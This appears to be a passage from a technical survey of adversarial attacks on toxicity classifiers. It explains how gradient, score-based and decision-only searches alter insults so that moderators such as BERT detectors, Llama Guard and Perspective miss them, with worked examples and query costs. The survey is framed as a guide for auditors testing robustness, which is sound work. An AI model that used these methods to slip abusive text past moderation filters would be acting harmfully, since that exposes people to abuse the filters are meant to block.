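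HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of items when it used only flips and any wrong category counted as success. In a separate run that also allowed insertions and deletions, it changed an average of 4.18% of characters to get a wrong answer with at least 0.5 confidence. In a 240-character news item, that is about ten letters, enough to misspell ten words. Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required a confidence of 0.9, beam search produced a wrong answer on more than 90% of items. An attacker without access to the model that tried random letter changes did much worse, but it is a weak comparison because it had no method for finding the important words.

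Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether people could still read altered news items by asking crowd workers to classify 600 items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions. This is good evidence that the topic remained recognisable. But a reader can recognise a sports report with several ruined words, while an insult may depend on one word, so the result doesn't carry over directly to toxic comments.

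Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at how a misspelling changed the network's internal representation of a word. After one letter changed "local" to "loral", the closest words in that representation included "moral" and "coral". A word-level model would have treated "loral" as unknown, but the character-level model gave it a specific, wrong meaning.

The same formula works for whole words if each one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a film-review classifier. A replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old word and be the same part of speech. The program could not replace function words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two flips, it found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. One of them changed "good" to "terrific" in a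 scathing review, which made the classifier misclassify it.

The gap between 98% and 2% is weak evidence that word-level models are safer, because the classifiers, tasks and limits all differed, and a limit of two words is strict.

### HotFlip on toxic comments

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) ran HotFlip on a toxicity classifier in *White-to-Black*. They trained a character-level network on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition, 9.5% of them toxic. It separated toxic from other comments well, with an AUC of 96.5% (guessing gives 50%). They counted how many letters each search had to flip to change a toxic comment's classification. The times below are calculated from the speeds they report for an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

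| Search | Average flips, all comments | Average flips, easier 85% | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position and letter | 56.0 | 24.57 | not given |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

The remaining 15% or so of comments mostly consisted of repeated profanities, and they account for nearly all the benefit of beam search. The averages imply that greedy search needed about 79 flips per comment in this group, while beam search with a beam of five needed about 18. Greedy search was almost as good for the other comments. Widening the beam from five to ten doubled the search time and saved almost no flips.

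HotFlip+ uses the gradient estimate to shortlist promising flips, then runs the classifier on those to get their real scores. Gil and colleagues check the shortlist this way because the estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". The more accurate scores saved more than one flip per comment, but the search took nearly three times as long as with a beam of ten.

These figures are edit counts, so they can't be compared with an attack success rate. A tester could calculate a success rate from them by setting a limit on flips and finding the share of comments that get past the classifier within it. With a limit of two flips, HotFlip would probably get most ordinary insults past this classifier but few comments full of repeated profanities.

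### Models that read subwords

BERT-based detectors and Llama Guard read subwords, and HotFlip's formula also works on these units. Looking up a subword's vector gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all the vectors, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain. A lookup has no gradient, but a multiplication does. If $e(a)$ and $e(c)$ are the vectors of the old and new subwords and $\nabla_{e_i} J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at position $i$, the estimated change becomes

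$$\big(e(c) - e(a)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{e_i} J.$$

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this form to choose word changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

However, a single letter no longer has its own entry. Doubling the "i" in "idiot" may replace one subword with three, and the gradient for the original subword does not describe that change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, avoid this problem by splitting the word before they attack it. Their program finds the words with the largest gradients, breaks each into at least three pieces, and looks for replacements for the middle pieces. For example, it might split "idiot" into "id", "i" and "ot", then replace "i" with "ii". Penalties discourage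 replacements that differ from the original pieces in length or in how they look when drawn as images.

On AG's News, this attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, while DeepWordBug lowered it to 23.7%. When the program picked words at random, accuracy fell only to 54.2%. The edits also lowered people's accuracy on the news items from 90.3% to 80.8%, a larger effect than HotFlip's edits seemed to have.

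Liu and colleagues report an average of 6.1 queries per item for their attack, against 319 for DeepWordBug. Each round of their attack can involve 300 gradient steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The 6.1 figure is far too low to include these steps, so the two counts don't measure the same work. Query counts matter to an attacker who pays for a service or faces a rate limit, but running time is a better comparison for someone who has the weights.

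### Searching over probabilities instead of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid HotFlip's large jumps. For each position in the text, their program keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At one position it might start with "idiot" at nearly 100% and gradually move weight to "fool". The model receives a blend of the tokens' vectors in these proportions:

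$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\, e(j),$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. Since the probabilities can change by tiny amounts, the program can follow the gradient in small steps and recompute it each time.

A blend of "idiot" and "fool" is not a word, so the program must eventually return to real text. It prepares for this with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the weights and sharpens them so that most blends are close to a single token. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the sum

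$$\ell_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_{1}\,\ell_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_{2}\,\ell_{\text{meaning}}.$$

The first term falls to zero once a wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The second is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, and the third is high when the text's meaning appears to differ from the original's. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two penalties count. After 100 steps, the program draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops when the classifier mislabels one.

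The attack cut a BERT model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews, at about 20 seconds per text. Guo and colleagues used no toxicity data. Their penalties allowed some obvious changes of meaning. In one of their successful news examples, the European Union opens accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. The method can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

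Both subword attacks choose tokens, but a website receives text and splits it into tokens again. Guo and colleagues' program might choose "jui" and "cy" to spell "juicy", which the model would then split into "juic" and "y". They found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens and calculated their results after splitting the text again. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 31.2% of words were split differently the second time, though this caused only 3% of attacks to fail. A tester should always submit the altered comment to the model as text before counting a success.

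### Attacks on BERT detectors and Llama Guard

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on Jigsaw comments or on ToxiGen, a set of GPT-3-generated statements about minority groups. Their attack shifts each subword's vector, within a fixed limit, in the direction that raises the loss, then substitutes nearby real tokens. In one of their examples, the classifier caught "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" but passed the sentence when the attack replaced "observations" with "terms" and left the insult unchanged.

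The reported success rates on Jigsaw are 67.9% against BERT and 32.6% against RoBERTa. Most of these successes were harmless comments that the classifier was made to flag, rather than toxic comments that evaded it. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts were toxic, yet the attack succeeded on 5,026 texts against BERT, so at least 4,443 of those successes (88%) must have been harmless comments. The ToxiGen rates, 69.1% and 60.8%, also combine both kinds of success, though about half of those texts were toxic.

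Furniturewala and Zubiaga also say the attack reduces every model to near-zero accuracy. They measured accuracy only on texts where the attack had already succeeded, so the result was bound to be close to zero.

The attack on Llama Guard 2 changed only the user's text, not the surrounding instructions. It reportedly succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, or 80.45%. But before any attack, the model classified only 69.2% of a smaller ToxiGen sample correctly. If that share held for the 2,000 texts, the model would have classified only about 1,384 correctly to begin with, so the reported successes probably include some texts it had already misjudged. The result shows that gradients can steer a large open-weight moderator, but it remains unclear how much of the abuse the model originally caught got through after the attack.

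An attacker with the weights can also use attention scores, which indicate how much the model draws on each word. *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German* (Khan, Shahid and Singh, 2022) used these scores to choose which words to change. Misspelling the chosen words succeeded 73.1% of the time on one dataset and 93.5% on another. Replacing them under strict limits on grammar and meaning succeeded 4.03% and 49.8% of the time. The classifier for the second dataset was only 69% accurate, compared with 84% for the first, which may explain part of the difference.

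The attention scores may not have helped much. When Gil and colleagues used attention to choose the position and picked the letter at random, they needed 70.6 flips on average, compared with 56.0 when they chose both at random. Khan and colleagues did not test an attacker that chose words at random, so the misspellings alone may account for most of the attack's effect.

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradients are misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), researchers altered a sentiment classifier so that its gradients pointed to function words such as "the". HotFlip tried to flip all of those words before the ones that mattered, so it needed more flips to change the verdict. An auditor who gets a low success rate from HotFlip should therefore repeat the test with a search that uses the classifier's scores instead of its gradients.

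## Searching with the classifier's scores: DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and ToxicTrap

A score-based search changes a word, submits the text and measures how far the score moves. It works on any classifier that returns a score, including commercial services such as Perspective. DeepWordBug, TextBugger, TextFooler and ToxicTrap all use versions of a greedy search guided by word importance ranking, but they differ in how they rank words and choose edits.

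### The shared procedure

The program first scores the whole comment. It then deletes each word in turn, or masks it with a placeholder for unknown words, and records how far the score falls. It ranks the words by this drop, largest first. Starting at the top of the ranking, it tries the permitted replacements for each word and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It stops when the classifier no longer labels the comment toxic, when it runs out of words, or when it reaches a limit on changes.

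Suppose an invented classifier with a threshold of 0.5 receives the comment "only a clueless fool would post this":

| Step | Texts submitted | Scores | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the comment | the original | 0.94 | 1 |
| Mask each word in turn | seven texts, each with one masked word | fool 0.55, clueless 0.81, post 0.92, the other four 0.93 or 0.94 | 8 |
| Replace "fool" | idiot, foool, simpleton, dunce | 0.96, 0.78, 0.70, 0.66 | 12 |
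| Keep "dunce" and replace "clueless" | ignorant, cluless, witless | 0.63, 0.57, 0.48 | 15 |

Masking "fool" lowers the score by 0.39 and masking "clueless" lowers it by 0.13, so the program starts with "fool". None of the four replacements for "fool" gets the comment past the classifier. The program keeps "dunce", which gives the lowest score, and then replaces "clueless" with "witless", which lowers the score to 0.48. The result, "only a witless dunce would post this", is still an insult.

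For a comment of $n$ words, the number of queries is

$$1 + n + \sum_i k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of permitted replacements for each word the program tries to change. In the example this is 1 + 7 + 4 + 3 = 15. If all seven words had four replacements each, there would be $5^7 = 78{,}125$ versions to check in an exhaustive search. Stricter limits save queries, because the program can reject a replacement before submitting it. In ToxicTrap's tests, requiring the same part of speech cut the average for a tweet from 59 queries to 48.

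Longer texts need more queries, but fewer per word. Jin and colleagues' attack on a BERT classifier used an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words, or roughly eight and five queries per word.

Ranking words one at a time can underrate an insult that a comment repeats. If "fool" appeared three times, masking one would leave the other two, and the score might barely change. All three could then rank below a word that matters much less.

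### Ranking the words

DeepWordBug's developers compared four ways of measuring a word's importance. Let $F$ be the classifier's score for the class it originally chose, and $x_1 \dots x_n$ the words of the text. The first measure, Replace-1, masks the word:

$$R_i = F(x_1 \dots x_n) - F(x_1 \dots x_{i-1}, \text{unknown}, x_{i+1} \dots x_n).$$

The temporal head score uses only the text up to the word, and the temporal tail score uses only the text from the word onwards:

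$$H_i = F(x_1 \dots x_i) - F(x_1 \dots x_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = F(x_i \dots x_n) - F(x_{i+1} \dots x_n).$$

The program would compute the head score of "fool" in the example by comparing "only a clueless fool" with "only a clueless", and the tail score by comparing "fool would post this" with "would post this". The fourth measure is a weighted sum of the two, $H_i + \lambda T_i$.

Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network, which processes a text in order, can produce every head score in a single pass. That helps only an attacker who can see the network's output after each word. If a service returns one score per text, the attacker would need a separate query for each shortened version.

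When Gao and colleagues compared the rankings on their eight datasets, with up to 30 edits per text, each network lost these average shares of its original accuracy:

| Ranking | Word-level network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 11% |
| Size of the gradient | 16% | 22% |
| Temporal head | 44% | 11% |
| Replace-1 | 63% | 49% |
| Combined head and tail | 64% | 30% |
| Temporal tail | 68% | 32% |

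Replace-1 is the safest choice in this comparison because it came close to the best result on the word-level network and did much better than the others on the character-level one, where the program ranked single characters instead of words.

The gradient did surprisingly badly for a method that needs full access to the model. Its 16% average seems to include a misprint, because the published table lists a 10% loss for a news dataset on which accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%. Correcting that entry would raise the average to 21%, still far below the loss from masking. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. This is probably because a misspelling turns the whole word into an unknown entry, a large change that masking measures directly, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change.

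TextFooler deletes each word instead of masking it, and adds a bonus if the deletion alone changes the verdict. If the class changes from $Y$ to $\bar{Y}$, the importance of word $w$ in text $X$ is

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big),$$

where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without that word. For all other words, only the first bracket counts. With a single toxicity score and a threshold, the bonus can't change the order, since a deletion that takes the score below the threshold already lowers it more than one that doesn't. It can matter for a classifier with classes such as "hate", "offensive" and "neither".

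Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. The ranked attack cut a BERT model's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 87%, while the random attack cut it only to 68.3%, a success rate of 21%. On news items, the success rates were 87% with the ranking and 14% without it.

An important word may have no useful replacement, however. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore rank words by their importance and by what the attack would gain from changing them. For each word, their attack, PWWS, computes the saliency $S_i$, which is the fall in score when the program masks the word. It also finds the synonym that lowers the score most and records that fall as $\Delta P_i^*$. The rank depends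 on the product

$$\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. The weights are much less unequal than the saliencies. In the example, "fool" has three times the saliency of "clueless" (0.39 against 0.13), but its weight is only $e^{0.26} \approx 1.3$ times as large. PWWS would therefore replace "clueless" first if the best synonym for "clueless" lowered the score over 1.3 times as much as the best synonym for "fool" did. Saliencies mostly lie between 0 and 1, so one word's weight is rarely more than about 2.7 times another's. The order of replacement depends mainly on how much each word's best synonym lowers the score.

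Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with ranking by saliency alone, using WordNet synonyms for both. On film reviews, PWWS reduced one network's accuracy to 5.5%, compared with 9.6% for saliency alone, and changed only 3.8% of the words instead of 14.4%. On a second network, the difference in words changed was much smaller, 3.4% against 4.7%. PWWS also lowered accuracy more than saliency alone did on all four news and question classifiers.

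More surprisingly, replacing words from left to right worked about as well as replacing them in order of saliency. Across six classifiers, the saliency order left accuracy lower on three, higher on two and the same on one. TextFooler's test with random words seems to have come out differently because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of changed words, while PWWS and the methods compared with it could keep replacing words until the verdict changed. A search without a limit can start with useless words and still reach the insult, so the ranking raises the success rate mainly when the tester limits the number of changes.

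PWWS needs many queries because it must score every replacement for every word before it changes anything. With four replacements for each of the seven words in the example, it would have used 36 queries by then, more than twice as many as the whole greedy search.

### Choosing the replacement

DeepWordBug uses the classifier's scores to rank the words, then misspells them in that order until it has used up its allowance of edits. It doesn't check the score between edits, so it needs only about one query per word, plus one to check the final text. But a comment that would have passed after a single misspelling still gets all the others, which makes it harder to read. The published figures measure the effect of 30 edits to the top-ranked words, so they don't show how few would have been enough.

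TextBugger tries up to five edits on a word (a space, a deletion, a swap, a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and a synonym) and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's score most. With access to the classifier's scores, it also scores each sentence separately before ranking words, and discards those that the classifier labels differently from the whole text. In a 100-word comment with ten sentences of equal length, only one of them abusive, this takes ten queries for the sentences and ten for the words in the abusive one, compared with 100 to rank every word.

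Some of TextBugger's failures come from these rules rather than from the classifier's robustness. If a comment is abusive only when its sentences are read together, the classifier may not label any of them toxic on its own, which leaves TextBugger nothing to attack. In the published pseudocode, the program also stops as soon as its chosen edit makes the text too different from the original, without checking whether one of the other four edits would have stayed within the limit.

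Before querying the classifier, TextFooler discards synonyms that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much. It then submits the comment with each remaining synonym in turn. If any get the comment past the classifier, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none do, it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word.

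The preference for similarity is a sensible precaution when testing toxicity classifiers, because the mildest replacement will often have the lowest score simply by making the comment less abusive. If "naive" had also been a permitted replacement for "clueless", with a score of 0.31, a program that always keeps the lowest score would have chosen it over "witless", although "witless" is closer to what the writer said.

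### Different attacks under the same name

Many testers run these attacks from software libraries, whose versions differ from the published ones. TextAttack's version of TextFooler accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, but Jin and colleagues give 0.7 in their paper. TextAttack's developers explain in the code that they chose 0.5 after analysing the program Jin and colleagues released. The developers also let verbs and nouns replace each other, which the paper does not mention.

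TextAttack's developers also found an error in how the original program compared sentences. It computed the angle between two sentence vectors without dividing it by π, so its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to $1 - 0.5/\pi \approx 0.841$ on the correct scale. TextAttack uses the corrected value, and ToxicTrap's limit of 0.84 looks like the same value rounded.

For short comments, the most important difference is that TextAttack compares windows of 15 words and skips this sentence check for shorter texts, such as a ten-word insult. A success rate for short tweets under these settings therefore comes from a looser attack than the one in the paper.

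DeepWordBug exists in at least three versions. The original applies one kind of misspelling without checking the result. The version in the TextAttack library tries four kinds on each word and keeps the best, so it needs more queries but can get past a classifier with fewer edits. The version in OpenAttack, another library, by default substitutes look-alike characters in at most five words. A report that a classifier "resisted DeepWordBug" means little unless it identifies the version.

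The original PWWS also replaces names, such as those of people and places, with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts of the original class. According to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*, the library leaves out this step because it requires the whole dataset and its labels. The omission is arguably an improvement for testing toxicity classifiers, since changing a name can change who the comment insults.

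TextAttack's ranking also differs in that its code multiplies each word's weight by the score after the best replacement, not by the change in score. This score is one minus the toxicity score. For a comment with a toxicity of 0.94, the two calculations are nearly the same, because the score starts at only 0.06. For a borderline comment with a toxicity of 0.55, the score starts at 0.45, so replacements that raise it by 0.10 and 0.30 count as 0.55 and 0.75. The second counts for only about 1.4 times as much as the first, instead of three times, so the weights have more influence on the order.

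### TextBugger's results on toxic comments

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on comments from Jigsaw's first public competition. They used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments and excluded any with more than 200 words. The average was 55 words. They had full access to three classifiers they had trained themselves, and only scores from the other five:

| Classifier | Access | Accuracy before | Success rate | Words changed | DeepWordBug's success rate |
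|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | full | 88.5% | 92.3% | 10.3% | not tested |
| Convolutional network | full | 93.5% | 82.5% | 10.8% | not tested |
| LSTM | full | 90.7% | 94.8% | 9.5% | not tested |
| Google Perspective | scores | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 33.5% |
| IBM Classifier | scores | 85.3% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Facebook fastText | scores | 84.3% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 31.8% |
| ParallelDots | scores | 72.4% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 79.3% |
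| Aylien | scores | 74.5% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 53.1% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which said they would fix them, and Perspective has since moved to a byte-based model. The Perspective result seems to assume a threshold of 0.5, since Li and colleagues treated a toxicity score of 22% as 78% non-toxic.

The higher success rates with full access can't be attributed to gradients, because the two groups contain different classifiers and the attacks with full access changed more words than those on any classifier in the other group except Aylien. Even with full access, TextBugger uses the gradient only to rank words, then chooses among the five edits by score. Measuring what the gradient added would require running both versions against the same classifier.

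The comparison with DeepWordBug is more informative, because both attacks targeted the same services. TextBugger succeeded more often on all five, and on four of them it changed fewer words than DeepWordBug, which altered a fixed 10%. On Perspective it was also faster, taking 103 seconds per comment instead of 400. Checking each edit against the classifier probably accounts for part of the advantage, but we can't tell from this test how much, because TextBugger also had more kinds of edits to choose from.

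The share of words changed was 4.0% on ParallelDots, or about two words in an average comment, but 32.0% on Aylien, or nearly 18 words, which is hard to describe as a small alteration. On the three classifiers to which the attacker had full access, changing 10% of the words at random succeeded at most 1.4% of the time.

### Six searches on the same classifiers

In ToxicTrap, Bespalov and colleagues tried six search methods on each classifier while keeping the permitted edits and limits the same, a comparison missing from TextBugger's results. Four were greedy searches that ranked words by gradient, deletion, masking, or the weighted saliency from PWWS. The other two were beam search and genetic search, which maintains a population of altered versions and repeatedly changes and recombines them.

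The table gives their results with part-of-speech matching, for the classifier that labels Jigsaw comments as toxic or not and for the one trained on tweets:

| Search | Success on Jigsaw | Queries per comment | Success on tweets | Queries per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, gradient | 98.7% | 27 | 67.6% | 50 |
| Greedy, deletion | 99.2% | 48 | 71.5% | 48 |
| Greedy, masking | 99.3% | 48 | 72.2% | 48 |
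| Greedy, weighted saliency | 99.2% | 407 | 74.7% | 179 |
| Genetic | 92.7% | 846 | 80.5% | 1,026 |
| Beam | 99.7% | 659 | 90.1% | 442 |

Ranking words by gradient takes a single gradient calculation instead of the one query per word that masking needs. On Jigsaw comments this saved 21 queries per comment, with a slightly lower success rate. On tweets it saved no queries overall, probably because the search used the queries saved on ranking to replace less important words. It changed 24% of the words in a successfully altered tweet, compared with 19% for masking.

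Using gradients did not save much time either. The attack on the Jigsaw classifier took 883 seconds with gradients and 939 with masking. On tweets, it took longer with gradients, 581 seconds compared with 425. An auditor who has the classifier's weights therefore loses little by ranking words with scores instead of gradients.

Full access could still be useful to an attacker, because the experiment tests only one simple use of gradients. ToxicTrap ranks words by the size of their gradients and ignores the direction, so a word can rank highly even if changing it would mostly raise the toxicity score. It also doesn't use the gradient to choose replacements, whereas HotFlip does. The result agrees with DeepWordBug's earlier finding that gradient size is a poor guide to a word's importance.

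Masking and deletion performed almost identically, so a test of a commercial service can use deletion, since any classifier can score a comment with a word missing. Masking relies on a placeholder for unknown words, which has a special meaning only in a model whose vocabulary contains it. Another classifier may process it as a strange string of characters.

On Jigsaw comments, weighted saliency used more than eight times as many queries as masking without raising the success rate. On tweets, it used almost four times as many and raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Bespalov and colleagues recommend masking for most purposes. That is reasonable for testing many comments with few queries or comparing versions of a classifier, but the tweet results show that masking can miss attacks that weighted saliency finds.

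### When the search finds nothing

On tweets, greedy search with masking failed on 27.8% of the comments it attacked, while beam search failed on only 9.9%. Even if beam search succeeded on every comment that greedy search had solved, it must also have succeeded on at least 64% of those where greedy search failed. Those comments therefore had an evasion within the same limits that greedy search missed. Larger changes don't explain the difference, since beam search altered 18.8% of the words on average and greedy search altered 19.4%.

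Greedy search misses such versions because it never returns to a rejected replacement. Suppose that "witless" had not been permitted in the earlier example and that the program could change only two words. It would choose "dunce", which scored 0.66, and then get no lower than 0.57 with "cluless dunce", so the attack would fail. "Ignorant simpleton" might have scored 0.46, but the greedy search would never try it, because "simpleton" scored 0.70 at the previous step, slightly worse than "dunce". A beam search that kept two versions would have continued with both words and found the combination.

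Extra queries don't guarantee a better search. On Jigsaw comments, genetic search used about 18 times as many queries as masking and succeeded less often. The small gap between masking and beam search on those comments doesn't show that greedy search is generally good enough, because the greedy search already succeeded more than 99% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Comparing search methods requires a classifier, or a set of limits, on which the simplest method often fails.

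The success rate from any of these searches is therefore a lower bound on the share of comments for which some permitted change would get past the classifier. To show that a comment has no such change, a tester would have to check every permitted version or prove mathematically that none would get past the classifier. A tester can tighten the bound with less computation by running the greedy search on every comment and then beam search only on those where it failed. On the tweet classifier, the combined success rate would be at least the 90.1% that beam search reached alone, because a comment would count as a success if either search succeeded.

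## Searching when only the verdict is visible

If an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.94 to 0.81, a score-based search can detect the drop, but an attacker with decision-only access sees "toxic" both times. Most programs for this setting therefore start from a heavily altered comment that already passes and work back towards the original.

### Why ranking words stops working

In the earlier example, "only a clueless fool would post this", masking any single word left the score above the threshold. A program that receives only verdicts would therefore get "toxic" seven times and have no basis for trying "fool" before "this".

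If the verdict comes back "toxic" with probability $p$, one query yields on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches one bit when both verdicts are equally likely. If 99 in 100 deletions leave the verdict at "toxic", a query yields about 0.08 bits. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, give this as the reason that score-based ranking fails here: deleting one word hardly ever changes the label.

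Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that changing a few words in a text already altered to pass the classifier often brings back the original verdict. Queries about such a text therefore reveal much more about which words matter than queries about the original text.

### Starting from a text that passes

*TextDecepter* (2020) was an early decision-only attack that looked for an important sentence and then for a critical word in it. Most later work instead follows *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020). Its program replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms until the classifier's verdict changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. It then restores original words as long as the text still passes. Finally, it looks for better substitutes for the words it could not restore.

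Here is the procedure on the toy comment, with invented verdicts:

| Step | Text submitted | Verdict | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the original | only a clueless fool would post this | toxic | 1 |
| Replace words at random | only a clueless fool would publish this | toxic | 2 |
| | only a naive fool would publish this | toxic | 3 |
| | only a naive jester would publish this | benign | 4 |
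| Restore original words | only a naive jester would post this | benign | 5 |
| | only a clueless jester would post this | toxic | 6 |
| | only a naive fool would post this | toxic | 7 |
| Try closer substitutes | only a witless jester would post this | benign | 8 |
| | only a witless simpleton would post this | toxic | 9 |
| | only a witless dunce would post this | benign | 10 |
| Try restoring again | only a witless fool would post this | toxic | 11 |
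| | only a clueless dunce would post this | toxic | 12 |

The program found a passing text after four queries, but "only a naive jester would publish this" is barely insulting. The next eight queries reduced the changed words from three to two and found substitutes closer to what the writer said. They would not have affected the attack success rate, because the comment already counted as a success at query 4. The query total is low because the example has only a few substitutes per word, while Maheshwary and colleagues allow up to 50.

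Without scores, the program chooses between two passing texts by using a sentence encoder to measure how similar each is to the original. The encoder runs on the attacker's own computer, so these comparisons use no queries.

In the last stage, Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic search with a population of 30 passing texts. To improve a text, the program picks a changed position and restores the original word. If that brings back the original verdict, the program tries synonyms there instead and keeps the passing text most similar to the original, which can take 51 queries for one position. It also combines pairs of texts by choosing each word at random from one or the other. The search runs for up to 100 rounds.

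Restoring original words accounts for most of the reduction in changed words. On long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoration alone cut this to 6.0%, and restoration followed by the genetic search cut it to 3.1%. Later papers call this attack HLBB, HLA or HLGA.

### Getting closer with fewer queries

Later methods mostly keep the random start but try to use fewer queries to move back toward the original text. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, treat each replacement as a move from the original word's vector to the substitute's. TextHoaxer collects these moves in a matrix and adjusts it to make the text more similar to the original, with fewer and smaller changes. LeapAttack samples changes to estimate which direction would bring the text closer to the original, then looks for real words in that direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*,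 argue that both methods waste queries when these estimates are inaccurate.

HQA-Attack recalculates the order of restoration after each word it restores, because each restored word changes how much the others would help. Earlier programs decided the order once per round. With $n$ changed words, HQA-Attack's method takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ queries, or 55 for ten words.

For each word that it can't restore, HQA-Attack tries five random synonyms and provisionally keeps the passing one that makes the text most similar to the original. It then samples five synonyms of that word. Let $\bar v$ be the provisional word's vector and $\bar s$ the similarity of the text containing it, and let $v_j$ and $s_j$ be the same quantities for each sampled synonym. The program computes the direction

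$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{s_j - \bar s}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar s|}\,(v_j - \bar v),$$

which points towards synonyms that raised the similarity and away from those that lowered it. This calculation needs no queries. The program goes back to the classifier only to find a word in that direction that still passes.

TextHacker uses the results of earlier swaps to guide later ones. It keeps a weight for every substitute at every position. If it swaps one substitute for another and the text still passes, it adds 0.5 to the new word's weight and subtracts 1 from the old word's. The position's total therefore falls by 0.5, and TextHacker treats the position as less important. If the swap brings back the original verdict, it does the reverse, and the total rises. It then focuses on undoing changes at unimportant positions.

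Yu and colleagues tested how much the weights contribute by attacking a BERT model on long film reviews with 2,000 queries per review. With the weights, the attack succeeded on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Without them, it succeeded on 79.6% but changed 6.2% of the words. Comparing only the success rates would miss that the weights cut the share of words changed by almost half.

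Guo, Zhong and colleagues (*LBA*, 2026) criticise the earlier methods for settling one position and then moving on without returning to it. Their program can return to any position that the random start changed. It proposes a random substitute, estimates from earlier queries how much that position matters, and combines this estimate with measures of similarity and fluency. It usually submits only the more promising proposals to the classifier, but some randomness lets it occasionally try an unlikely one.

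### Working outwards from the original

Two other methods begin with the unaltered text. LimeAttack masks several words at once instead of one. In the toy comment, masking "clueless" and "fool" together would probably produce a benign verdict even though masking either alone does not. The program submits as many randomly masked versions as the text has words, then fits a linear model to the verdicts:

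$$g(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. A large weight $\theta_i$ suggests that the verdict depends on that word. The program then replaces the highest-ranked words, using a beam search.

With 1,000 queries, LimeAttack's success rate on short film reviews was 39.3% using this ranking and 30.1% choosing words at random. The ranking can still fail on a comment with several insults, because the classifier may label every masked version toxic, leaving no difference in verdicts to show which words matter.

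*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small group of words that keeps the verdict the same whatever happens to the rest. If the program keeps "clueless fool" and masks other words at random, the verdict will nearly always be "toxic", so it attacks those two words. It estimates the probability that the verdict stays the same for different groups, and sends more queries for groups whose estimates are still uncertain.

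Liang and colleagues compared eight decision-only attacks with a budget of 100 queries. Against BERT on short film reviews, PivotAttack succeeded 47.5% of the time. HyGloadAttack, a 2024 method that starts from a heavily altered text, reached 41.3%, and VIWHard, a 2025 method that selects important words with the help of a local model, reached 36.3%. Yelp reviews average more than 130 words, so the budget allowed less than one query per word on average, and none of the eight attacks exceeded 9.7%.

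Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a tester can run several in turn. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) selects a sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries.

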